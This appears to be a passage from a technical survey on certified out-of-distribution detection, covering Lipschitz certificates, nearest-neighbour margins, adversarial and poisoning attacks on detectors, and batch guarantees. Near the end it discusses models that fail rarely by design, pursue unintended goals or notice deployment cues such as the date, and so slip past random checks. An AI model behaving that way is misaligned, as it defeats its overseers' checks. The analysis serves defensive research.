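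One network was trained for each class in two image collections, then tested on whether it ranked new images of that class above images of the other nine classes. The first column of numbers is for unaltered images, and the others give the certified value for each limit on the attacker's change, measured in straight-line distance.

| Familiar class | No attack | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
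| Digits, average | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| Digit 0 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.962 |
| Digit 2 | 0.906 | 0.853 | 0.782 | 0.531 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, deer | 0.494 | 0.453 | 0.414 | 0.322 | 0.188 |

The certificates are useful for digits. A budget of 0.28, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel by between two and three of its 255 brightness steps, and the network for the digit 0 still has a guaranteed ranking probability of 0.962. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee falls below chance at a budget of 0.06, which, spread evenly, changes each colour value by less than a third of a step.

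The deer network meets the Lipschitz condition exactly but ranks deer above other images no better than chance, so a certified slope doesn't make the learned boundary correct. Two older one-class methods without certificates averaged 0.648 on CIFAR-10. On photographs of cats and dogs, OCSDF barely exceeded 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to their use of Euclidean distance between pixel values.

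OCSDF did better on tabular data, where its average rank over 19 data sets was 7.1 out of 15 methods. The Lipschitz constraint also matters. In two-dimensional examples, a network trained without it on the same kind of negatives had slopes of at least 27 to 1,421 at some training points, so a tiny change to the input could greatly alter its score.

### Certifying the nearest neighbour's label

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of its closest training point, so the triangle inequality also limits how far an attacker can shift the distances it compares. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, define the margin as the distance to the nearest training point of any other class minus the distance to the nearest one of the correct class. An alteration of size ε can lower the first distance by at most ε and raise the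 second by at most ε, so the label can't change until ε reaches half the margin.

If the nearest 7 is 1.0 away and the nearest other digit is 2.6 away, the margin is 1.6, and moving the input by less than 0.8 cannot change the label. With only these two training points, this limit is exact if they lie in opposite directions from the input, but an attacker must move the input by 1.8 if they lie in the same direction.

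The bound also holds for distances between embeddings if the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this on handwritten digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

| Where they measure distance | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81% | 41% |
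| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80% | 36% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 27% | 0.01% |

The deeper layers were slightly more accurate but had much smaller certified radii. The cap on the network's slope keeps it from stretching distances but not from shrinking them, and the margin shrinks with them. For the first layer, an actual attack found alterations that averaged 1.82 in size, about twice the certified radius.

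These figures count only correctly classified digits, because the margin is measured from the true label. A deployed classifier doesn't have that label and must use its own prediction, which may be wrong.

### A floor on the distance between classes

*COMPLEX* tries to certify the neighbour's label using a lower bound on distances between embeddings. It works with summaries of a data set's shape, which record how clusters and loops appear and merge as scale and density vary. A fixed formula turns each summary into a vector, without training a network.

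Under a condition called coherence, two summaries at least τ apart have embeddings at least τ/(4√K) apart, where K is the number of reference points in each of eight views of the summary. With K = 200 and τ = 1.22, this lower bound is 0.0216. Suppose a test embedding is within half this bound of its nearest training neighbour, and every training summary with a different label is at least τ from that neighbour. By the triangle inequality, every differently labelled embedding is then farther from the test embedding than the neighbour is. The rule accepts the neighbour's label and gives it a radius of stability, but doesn't check whether the label is correct.

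The rule accepted at most 1.5% of test cases on a benchmark of simulated point clouds in five classes. The typical nearest neighbour was at 12 to 25 times the maximum distance the rule allows. A tighter floor would hardly have helped, because the nearest example of the second-closest class was typically only 10% to 13% farther away than the nearest example of any class. The rule still accepted less than 1.5% when the smallest observed distance between classes replaced the floor.

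Sitawarin and Wagner's margin needs no floor, since it uses the measured distances, and it would give almost every test cloud some certified radius. That radius would be tiny, however, because the formula can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 141, and half the margin has to be divided by this factor to get a radius in the original metric. The same factor affects *COMPLEX*'s certificate. Even an exact copy of a training example would get a radius of only 0.00008, compared with a τ of 1.22.

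The proof also assumes that the reference points cover the data well enough, but the experimental configurations don't meet this assumption. *COMPLEX* relies instead on a check of 1,000 pairs of summaries from different classes, all of which were coherent in the final configuration.

A classifier that combines information from many training examples was about 91% accurate on the same embedding, compared with 78% for the nearest-neighbour rule. A Lipschitz certificate for the more accurate classifier applied to 99.8% of test cases, but its median radius was about a millionth. The classifier's accuracy came from a function that changes very steeply, and this steepness makes the Lipschitz radius small.

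### Detecting alterations from the gap between class scores

A classifier's scores can also reveal tampering without measuring distance to training data. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. An attacker who can make only small changes to an input can push it just across a decision boundary but not far beyond it, so the gap at the altered input must be small.

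Suppose the classifier assigns the original to class A and the altered input to class B. Let L be the classifier's Lipschitz constant and ε the size of the alteration. The lemma states:

gap at the altered input ≤ √2 × L × ε − gap at the original

The proof uses the score for B minus the score for A. At the original input, this difference is at most minus the gap there. At the altered input, it is at least the gap there, so it rises by at least the sum of the two gaps. The scores as a whole move by at most L × ε, so the difference between two of them changes by at most √2 × L × ε.

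The gap at the original input is unknown but can't be negative, so the detector can reject every input whose gap is below √2 × L × ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, it rejects gaps below 0.42 and catches every alteration of up to 0.3 that changes the class. A digit classifier could still accept a photograph of a truck, because a large gap doesn't measure resemblance to the training data.

On a network with a known Lipschitz constant L of 1, this detector rejected 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images for ε = 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3 and 95% for 1. Zhang and colleagues report that an existing rule for the same network, which rejects inputs whose certified radius is below ε, had a false-alarm rate of 59% at ε = 0.3. But the two rules are the same if the radius is calculated in the standard way, as the gap divided by √2 × L. The improvement must therefore come from how they calculated the radius or the constant,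 rather than from the lemma.

### When the constant is unknown

For most classifiers in use, no useful Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a far too pessimistic value, and that standard attention layers, which many recent networks use, have no Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space.

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local constant for each input. Their first practical detector runs a ten-step search within ε of the received input for a point, the probe, that the classifier assigns to a different class. It measures the gap at the probe relative to the received input's class, so the gap is negative if the class has changed. The estimate is:

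L′ = (gap at the input − gap at the probe) / (√2 × ε)

The detector rejects the input if the sum of the two gaps is at most √2 × L′ × ε. Substituting the estimate for L′ turns the right-hand side into the gap at the input minus the gap at the probe, so the condition holds exactly when the gap at the probe is zero or less. The detector therefore rejects an input whenever its own search changes the predicted class or reaches a tie.

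This test is sensible because if the input is a successful attack within the budget, the original lies within ε and has a different class, so a perfect search would always find a change. A ten-step search can miss it, which is how the practical detector falls short of the formal one. The second practical detector also moves to a nearby point where the classifier is more confident and includes that point in the estimate. By the triangle inequality, it rejects everything the first detector rejects with the same probe, and possibly more.

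With the first detector, an attack counts as certified if the detector rejects it and L′ is at least the sum of the gaps at the altered input and the original, divided by √2 times the distance between those two inputs. With the second, the condition uses the more confident nearby point instead of the altered input, and the search must also have changed the predicted class or reached a tie. The researchers can check these conditions because they made the attacks and have the originals. The operator of a deployed detector doesn't have the originals and so can't tell which rejections are certified, and accepted inputs get no certificate.

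The table shows results for the second detector, with a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The certified shares are percentages of all successful attacks. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the detector and maximises the gap for the wrong class. The last column uses the largest of several local estimates.

| Data | ε | False alarms | Certified, standard attack | Certified, informed attack | Informed attack, several estimates |
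|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 29.9% | 75.0% | 8.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 78.8% | 30.5% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 9.4% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 32.8% | 80.4% | 25.4% | 95.7% |

The detector rejected at least 98% of the successful attacks in all these tests, including those by informed attackers. But a certificate should hold for every attack within the budget, and the certified share on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 8.5% when the attacker changed strategy. The certified share is therefore better understood as a result for the attacks tested than as a guarantee against other attacks.

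Using several estimates restores most of the certified share, but it raises the false alarm rate by up to 7.3 percentage points and roughly doubles the computing time. Training the classifier on adversarial examples reduces false alarms. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, the false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2% because fewer genuine images were close to a decision boundary.

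## The assumptions compared: metric, smoothness and coverage

The six kinds of certificate prove different things and rest on different assumptions.

| Certificate | What it proves | Distance between | Constant needed | Assumption about the data | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound for a learned model | The model's error is below a known limit | State-command pairs | Lipschitz constant of the error | The true system is deterministic, with training points close together | Deterministic with a known constant, probabilistic with an estimated one |
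| Uncertainty difference bound | An ensemble disagrees about as much as it does at a neighbour | Embeddings, in every model | Lipschitz constant of the heads | One reference point is close to the input in every model | Deterministic |
| Gaussian-process variance | The variance is low near a training point | Inputs or embeddings, in length scales | Kernel and noise variance | None for the variance; for the error, the true function is a typical draw from the process | Deterministic for the variance, probabilistic for the error |
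| Low confidence far from the data (CCU) | A confident prediction means that a training point lies within a known distance | Rescaled pixels | Widths and weights of the two density models | None for the proof; training uses a stand-in for OOD data | Deterministic |
| Rejection threshold | The detector rejects at most a chosen share of in-distribution inputs | Usually embeddings | None for false alarms; the embedding's Lipschitz constant for SPADE's theorem on attacks | Held-out and new in-distribution inputs are exchangeable | Probabilistic |
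| Bounded distance score | A small alteration changes the score only slightly | Pixels or embeddings | Lipschitz constant of the network, or 1 for plain distance | The training set stays fixed | Deterministic |

The probabilities in the last column refer to different risks. For Knuth and colleagues, the risk is that an estimated constant is too low, in which case the error bound may fail repeatedly in the same place. For a conformal threshold, the risk is rejecting an in-distribution input. For a Gaussian process, the risk is that the true function is an unusual draw from the process.

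### Choosing a metric

Pixel distance compares two images pixel by pixel, regardless of what they show, so it can put a shifted copy of a digit farther from the original than a blank image or a different digit. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. Moving the stroke 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, which gives a distance of √80, or about 8.9. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3. Adding a 16-pixel bar at the top of the original stroke turns the 1 into a 7 and gives a distance of 4.

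A network can learn to ignore such shifts, which is why engineers prefer distances between embeddings. But the network also learns to ignore other differences, including some that would reveal an OOD input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a theorem about this for models trained on a single domain. Suppose that almost all variation in the embeddings, for both in-distribution and OOD inputs, lies in the directions that separate the known classes. If the two groups also look similar along those directions, their distances to the k-th nearest neighbour have nearly the same distribution. The theorem bounds only the absolute gap between the two sets of distances, so a detector could still separate them if the distances within each set varied less than the gap.

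Li and colleagues measured how much information an embedding has lost. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to tell in-distribution embeddings from OOD ones, using labelled examples of both. A real detector doesn't have labelled OOD examples, but even with them the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD collections. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method based on these embeddings. That is a little too strong, since a curved boundary might separate them better, but a detector that has never seen the OOD inputs is unlikely to find one.

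They also tested a detector that measures distance to class centres, restricting it to the directions most useful for a given OOD collection. Its ranking probability rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect therefore can't choose the best metric in advance.

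The ranking of detectors also changes with the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared about twenty scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. For images moderately or very unlike the training data, the best scores on the convolutional network included NNGuide, which uses nearby training embeddings, and CTM, which compares an embedding with a typical one for each class. On the transformer, a score based on gradients and another based on reconstruction error were more consistently among the best.

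They attribute the difference to the shape of the embeddings. When they trained the convolutional network on many classes, each class gathered tightly around its own centre, so in-distribution images lay close to a centre and many OOD images fell between the centres. The transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training, and its classes were less compact. The two networks differ in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. The comparison is still consistent with the results for SPADE, where changing the network cut the false-alarm rate in one test from 77% to 0.5%.

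Distance is even misleading in some embeddings, such as those of Park and colleagues' BYOL networks. For the larger of these networks, the length of an image's embedding tracked prediction confidence better than its nearest-neighbour distance did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.20 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Obtaining a Lipschitz constant

A certificate needs a number at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Engineers can prove an upper bound for a finished network, estimate the constant from samples, or design the network so that the constant can't exceed a chosen value.

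Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all networks. The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, cite experiments in which this bound was too high by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. In an example they give, one unit multiplies its input by 1,000 and replaces negative results with zero, and the next multiplies by −1,000 and does the same. The output is zero for every input, so the true constant is 0, but the bound is one million.

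Setting the bound on the Lipschitz constant too high keeps the guarantee true but makes it less useful. If an engineer can tolerate a change of 0.1 in a model's uncertainty and the true constant is 2, the detector could accept inputs within 0.05 of a training point. With a bound 100 times too high, it could accept only those within 0.0005.

Kuang and colleagues tighten the bound by penalising the product of the layers' constants during training, and by changing the network's design so that the product can be nearly exact. One of their networks classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly. The product gave an upper bound of 6 on its constant, and a search for the pair of inputs with the steepest slope gave a lower bound of 5.5. Upper bounds for comparable networks had ranged from 50 to 500.

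An estimate from samples may instead be too low, which makes the guarantee false for some inputs. The method of Knuth and colleagues also requires independent samples for the estimate, although the model's training data may come from anywhere.

Steep regions are harder to find in higher dimensions. Suppose the error changes sharply only inside a small cube whose sides are a tenth as long as those of the whole region. In two dimensions, this cube makes up 1% of the region, and both points of a random pair land in it about once in 10,000 pairs. In twelve dimensions, as with the quadrotor, a single random point lands in it about once in a trillion draws, so no realistic sample would include a point from it.

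Knuth and colleagues could in principle have used proven bounds for the two constants that concern only the learned model. They estimated these by sampling too, because the method that gave tight bounds couldn't handle networks as large as theirs.

A network whose constant is fixed by design has its guarantee from the start. According to Brau and colleagues, such a network can certify a prediction in a single run, while exact verification of ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete. But the network may no longer fit the data well, as with OCSDF on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues also note that a known constant doesn't ensure large certificates. A linear classifier's distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but if most inputs lie close to the boundary, their certified radii are tiny. Training must therefore push the boundary away from the data.

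Capping each layer also doesn't guarantee a small constant for a function built from the network's output. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use a network in which no layer's weight matrix stretches distances. But their certificate depends on a function that squares the network's output and multiplies it twice by the robot's state. They put this function's steepest slope at about 600 on a region of radius 3. That figure, 2 × 100 × 3, includes only the first of the two terms in their formula, so the proven limit is higher.

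None of these methods gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of an unknown true function, so error bounds still need an assumption about that function.

### Coverage and dimension

Even with a good metric and an exact constant, a certificate is useful only if new inputs usually have a training point nearby. Suppose N training points are spread evenly at random over a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions. Ignoring the edges of the cube, a ball around a new input can expect to hold one training point if its radius is

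r = (1 / (N × V))^(1/n)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With a million points, r is about 0.0006 in 2 dimensions and 0.23 in 10. To bring the radius in 10 dimensions down to 0.0006 would take about 10³² points.

The figure of 0.23 is also optimistic. In 10 dimensions, only about 0.2% of the cube lies at least 0.23 from every face, so almost every ball extends outside the cube, where there is no data, and would have to be larger to hold one point. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest of a million random points would be only about 5% closer than an average one, so knowing which point is nearest would reveal little about how the two points are related.

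For a worst-case guarantee, every part of the region needs a training point nearby. The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together cover a region. For a region that is itself a ball of radius R in n dimensions:

(R/r)ⁿ ≤ N(r) ≤ (1 + 2R/r)ⁿ

The lower limit holds because the small balls together must have at least the volume of the large one. The upper limit comes from choosing points in the region, each more than r from all earlier ones, until no such point is left. Balls of radius r around the chosen points then cover the region. Balls of half that radius don't overlap and fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2, which limits their number. If R is 10 times r, the covering number is between 100 and 441 in 2 dimensions, and between 10 billion and 17 trillion in 10 dimensions.

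A loose bound on the Lipschitz constant further increases the number of points needed. If the bound is 100 times too high, the accepted radius is 100 times smaller, and the same coverage in n dimensions takes roughly 100ⁿ times as many points. That is 10,000 times as many in 2 dimensions and 10²⁰ times as many in 10.

Random data also need more points than a careful arrangement would. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* considers data with a diameter of at most R and a detector that accepts anything within τ of a training point. The proof divides the space into fewer than M = (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ cubes, each small enough that one training point in it brings the whole cube within τ. To keep the false-alarm rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

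(M/ε) × ln(M/δ)

training points. (The printed formula has ε in place of δ, but the proof requires δ.) With R/τ = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.05, this is about 155,000 points in 2 dimensions and about 10²¹ in 10. Fewer may suffice, since the cubes overestimate the covering number.

Real data rarely fill the space around them. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite evidence that image data lie on low-dimensional surfaces. If the data lie on a smooth two-dimensional sheet, the exponent in the covering number is 2, however many pixels each image has. This can make coverage achievable with a practical number of training points and keep false alarms low. It does not reduce misses, because the balls around the training points extend off the sheet in every direction, as they did off the circle. Inputs from a planner or an attacker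 may lie off the sheet, unlike new draws from the same distribution.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier exploit the low dimension by projecting embeddings onto the directions in which the training data vary most, which improved several detectors. The theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* suggests a risk, because it concerns OOD inputs that differ from familiar ones mainly in directions with little variance. Discarding those directions makes the remaining space easier to cover, but it also removes the evidence that such an input is unusual.

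### When OOD detection is learnable

The learnability results concern whether any detector can learn to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs from training data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. It is non-uniformly learnable if a detector always succeeds given enough data, but how much it needs depends on the unknown distributions.

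The paper's 2025 no-free-lunch theorem rules out the uniform standard when the possible distributions are too varied. Let α be the share of arriving inputs that are OOD.

1. Take 3N possible inputs and choose 2N of them at random to be in distribution. The other N are OOD.
2. Give the detector N training draws. At least half of the in-distribution inputs are then missing from its training data.
3. Among the inputs it hasn't seen, the detector can't distinguish the two kinds. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the in-distribution arrivals, for an error rate of at least (1 − α)/2. If it accepts them all, it accepts every OOD input, for an error rate of α.
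4. Accepting some and rejecting others can't, on average, beat the better of these two options.

Therefore, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. If at most a third of inputs are OOD, the smaller is α, the error rate of a detector that accepts every input.

Requiring that the two distributions never overlap isn't enough to solve this. Suppose in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a tiny gap, and every OOD input is the same point inside that gap. With a finite training set, the detector can't distinguish this gap from the ordinary spaces between its data points. The paper proves that no detector can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in such cases, even under the non-uniform standard. If α is 10%, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

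The result changes under the separation assumption from the circle example, which is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from the support. Accepting everything within τ of a training point then never accepts an OOD input, and more data reduce the false alarms. If the support also has a known maximum diameter, the sample size given above is enough, and detection is uniformly learnable. Without such a limit, the support can always contain more isolated clusters than the training data cover, so detection is only non-uniformly learnable.

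A weaker separation assumption can also work, namely that the supports don't overlap and the density of OOD inputs can't change abruptly. That density is then zero at every in-distribution point and low nearby, so small balls around the training points contain few OOD inputs. A model's Lipschitz constant can't replace this assumption about the smoothness of the OOD distribution.

The paper concludes that OOD detection "may not be as impossible in theory as previously thought". It suggests that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as separation, and because nobody chooses the distributions to defeat the detector, but it acknowledges that the theory does not yet fully explain this success. The paper's optimism seems justified for separated data. The non-uniform standard gives no sample size in advance, but an engineer can measure the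 false-alarm rate on held-out inputs and collect more data if it is too high. The distance τ is harder to determine, because in-distribution data contain no information about where OOD inputs begin.

Two other results show why some such assumption is unavoidable. A nearest-neighbour detector reduces each input to one number, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, other distributions produce the same distribution of that number as in-distribution inputs do. For a digit classifier, a collection of only sevens could have the same distribution of distances to the training data as ordinary digits. The collection would be OOD in the strict sense, but a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary digits would also reject 5% of these sevens.

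*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold to the unlabelled inputs they receive. High scores may become more common because the in-distribution data have drifted, or because a share π of arrivals are OOD inputs that look just like the most unusual α of in-distribution ones (α here is the permitted false-alarm rate). The detector receives the same scores in both cases. To keep its false-alarm rate at α after a drift, it may reject at most α of all arrivals. In the other case, it can therefore catch at most this share of the OOD inputs:

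α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 5% and π at 10%, the limit is about 34%. A detector can exceed it only with labels or a further assumption that distinguishes the two cases.

Separation is the assumption that allows a nearest-neighbour certificate to prove that an input is in distribution in the strict sense. Most certificates in the table don't assume separation, and they avoid the impossibility results by proving something else, such as a bound on the model's error near its training data.

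## What an accepted input does and does not guarantee about the model

An engineer who accepts an input usually wants to rely on the model's answer to it. That decision can rest on four different claims:

- **Nearness:** the input is close to the training data.
- **Stability:** the model's output changes little between the input and its neighbour.
- **Correctness:** the model's output is right.
- **Acceptability:** the model's behaviour does no serious harm and breaks no rule that the engineer has set.

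Stability does not imply accuracy, and accuracy does not imply acceptable behaviour. A pharmacy's chatbot that reads out a customer's prescription to a stranger may be stable and accurate, but its behaviour is unacceptable. A weather model that is off by half a degree is wrong but does no harm.

| Claim | What reaches it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Measured distance, a confident CCU prediction or a low Gaussian-process variance | A metric that suits the data |
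| Stability | Uncertainty difference bounds and certified radii | A Lipschitz constant for the model |
| Correctness | Error bounds for learned models | An assumption about the true function |
| Acceptability | Error bounds, if the planner also keeps clear of obstacles | A definition of harm, such as a collision |

A conformal rejection threshold reaches none of the four for a single input, because it only limits how often the detector rejects familiar ones.

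### From a correct neighbour to a correct answer

A nearby training point proves that a classifier is correct on a new input only if the classifier is correct on the training point and neither its prediction nor the true label changes between the two. Of these conditions, a Lipschitz constant for the classifier can establish only that the prediction stays the same.

Models are often wrong on their own training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a model that failed to learn one traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. If one training image in 200 shows that sign, the model can misread it every time and still be 99.5% accurate. A new photograph of the sign lies close to the training images, so a distance check accepts it. Engineers can guard against this by comparing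 the model's answer on the neighbouring training image with that image's label.

The true label can also change over a short distance. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be an ordinary draw from the training distribution. Li and colleagues point out that such inputs are uncertain without being OOD, while a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane. They conclude that uncertainty about the label is different from uncertainty about whether the input is in distribution. As a result, methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting a model's own errors, according to studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026).

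A model can even pass a check because it is too stable. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) considers a detector that examines the next state a robot's model predicts, rather than the state the robot will actually reach. Suppose that changing a command by d moves the real next state by at least m × d, but moves the predicted one by at most L × d, where L is smaller than m. If the model's error at the original command was e, the triangle inequality gives:

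error at the new command ≥ (m − L) × d − e

With m = 1, L = 0.1, e = 0.05 and d = 1, the error is at least 0.85. The predicted state has moved by at most 0.1, so the detector may still accept it. In the extreme case, a model whose output doesn't depend on the command always predicts the same familiar state, and the detector never raises an alarm.

### Adversarial neighbours

An attacker can try to make the model err by slightly altering a genuine image. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, a common limit in tests, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. Two images that differ by 0.1 in every value are 5.5 apart. A detector that accepts any image within 5 of a training image therefore accepts every such alteration of a training image, or of a new image within 3.2 of a training image.

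The detector correctly measures the altered image as close to the data. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can make smaller changes, and the detector would also reject more genuine images.

A certified radius of more than 1.7 around the original image rules out such attacks. Detectors that work on embeddings may flag an alteration that pixel distance misses, but the perturbation bound proved for SPADE is too small to guarantee this.

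### Poisoned neighbours

Nearest-neighbour certificates assume that the training set is trustworthy. If someone plants a photograph of a truck among the digit images, similar photographs fall within the detector's threshold. If the planted photograph is labelled 7 and the model learns that label, the recorded error at that point is zero, and an error bound then certifies 7 as the correct label for nearby photographs of trucks.

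*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) describes attacks that make a detector accept outliers by tampering with a small share of the training data. Checking the labels isn't a sufficient defence. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which poisoning was highly effective even though the attacker added only correctly labelled data.

Using the k-th nearest neighbour makes the detector harder to fool, because one planted point is no longer enough. The CIFAR-10 detector of Sun and colleagues uses k = 50 and 50,000 training images, so an attacker would have to plant 50 images, still only 0.1% of the training set, before the detector accepted inputs in a region far from all genuine data.

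Another defence is to find the poisoned items before training. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that a poisoned item, as the paper defines it, can't be exchangeable with clean data. A defender who has some data known to be clean can therefore run a statistical test for items that break exchangeability. The paper leaves open how much clean data this takes. It also doesn't rule out poisoned items that individually have the same distribution as clean ones. For example, a copy of an earlier item has the same distribution as any other draw, but it always matches that particular item, so the items are no longer exchangeable.

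### Rare failures and average guarantees

Even with honest data and no attacker, a model that performs well on average can have rare, severe failures. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious failure. The engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures over a million inputs.

A model could also fail by design, but only rarely. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random checks and about a 63% chance of giving at least one catastrophic answer in the next 10,000.

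Some AI alignment researchers argue that an average guarantee on the training distribution is too weak for a system powerful enough to cause irreversible damage. They want assurance that the system will never fail too badly, even on new kinds of input or with small probability. They also distinguish benign failures, in which the system handles a novel situation badly, from malign ones, in which it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal. Distance checks are best suited to benign failures, because novelty causes them, whereas a malign failure could depend on a small detail in an otherwise familiar input.

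The researchers consider three ways to get closer to a worst-case guarantee, each with a weakness:

- **Searching for failures and training on them.** Nature may produce failures that the search never finds. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a year of searching finds 24 and a thousand years finds only 34.
- **Proving that no input leads to a bad output.** This is computationally hard for large models, and someone has to define "bad" precisely.
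- **Inspecting the model's internal computation.** This may reveal the conditions under which it would misbehave, but nobody can guarantee that the inspection shows all of them in an understandable form.

Random checks during deployment compare a sample of the model's answers with trusted ones. This measures the model's average performance in use, even if the training data came from a different distribution. Whether such checks add anything to the usual theory is disputed. The case for them starts from the fact that a finite training set doesn't determine the distribution it came from. For any training set and any new input outside it, some distribution could have produced the data and also give the new input any probability we choose. A model's behaviour on new inputs therefore depends partly on which functions its training procedure favours. Deployment also differs from training in ways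 a model could detect, such as the date.

The main objection is that checking randomly selected inputs is just ordinary validation. Random selection ensures that the checked and unchecked inputs come from the same distribution, so the standard theorem applies. Both sides eventually agreed that matching the training and validation data mostly affects how capable the model is, while matching the validation and deployment data supports the safety guarantee. They still disagreed about replacing the trusted answer with a justification that convinces a human, because a convincing justification can be wrong. Either way, the guarantee holds only on average.

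Lipschitz certificates are stronger in this respect, because they cover every input within their radius, however rare. Suppose a harm score from 0 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and equals 0.01 at a training point. No input within 0.1 of that point can score above 0.06. But a model that misbehaves in response to a small detail must change steeply there, so any correct upper bound on its Lipschitz constant is large and the certificate becomes useless. An estimate from random samples would probably miss the steep region and be too low.

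### Certifying a whole batch

A different approach certifies the model's average error on a batch of new inputs. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner receives labelled training data and an unlabelled batch of the data the model will run on. It either rejects the whole batch or returns a model with a guaranteed bound on its error. If the inputs come from the training distribution, the learner must accept with high probability.

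In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend this to neural networks that predict numbers. They approximate the possible functions by weighted sums of features. The averages of the features' pairwise products determine the root-mean-square difference between any two such sums, so if these averages nearly match on the training and test samples, two functions that are close on one sample are also close on the other.

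Let h be the model fitted to the training data, and f the function with the smallest total error on the two distributions. All errors are root mean squares, and we ignore small terms.

1. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the difference between h and f on the test data.
2. If the comparison passes, that difference is at most about what it is on the training data.
3. On the training data, h and f differ by at most the sum of their errors.

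This gives:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ

Here λ is the total error of f on the training and test distributions. The result does not require test inputs to be near training inputs, and it requires almost nothing of the test distribution beyond a limit on how extreme its labels can be.

The problem is that λ generally cannot be estimated without test labels, as Stavropoulos notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). Suppose a spam filter learns that messages with a certain invoice are harmless, and fraudsters then start sending identical messages. If every label reverses while the inputs stay the same, the learner has to accept the batch. Any filter that is wrong on a share e of the old messages is wrong on 1 − e of the new ones, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

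The guarantee is loose even without a shift. If the best possible error is 5%, then λ is 10% and the total limit on error is 15%, three times the optimum. Stavropoulos removes the training-error term by changing what the learner optimises, which lowers the limit to λ plus a small allowance, or about 10% in this example. This version of the problem is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels.

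Computing time is another limitation. The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units and suitable bounded training data. For general networks with 1-Lipschitz units, the exponent in the running time grows roughly as k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer, t is the depth and ε is the permitted excess error. With k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 2^1,265 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is far more than any computer could perform.

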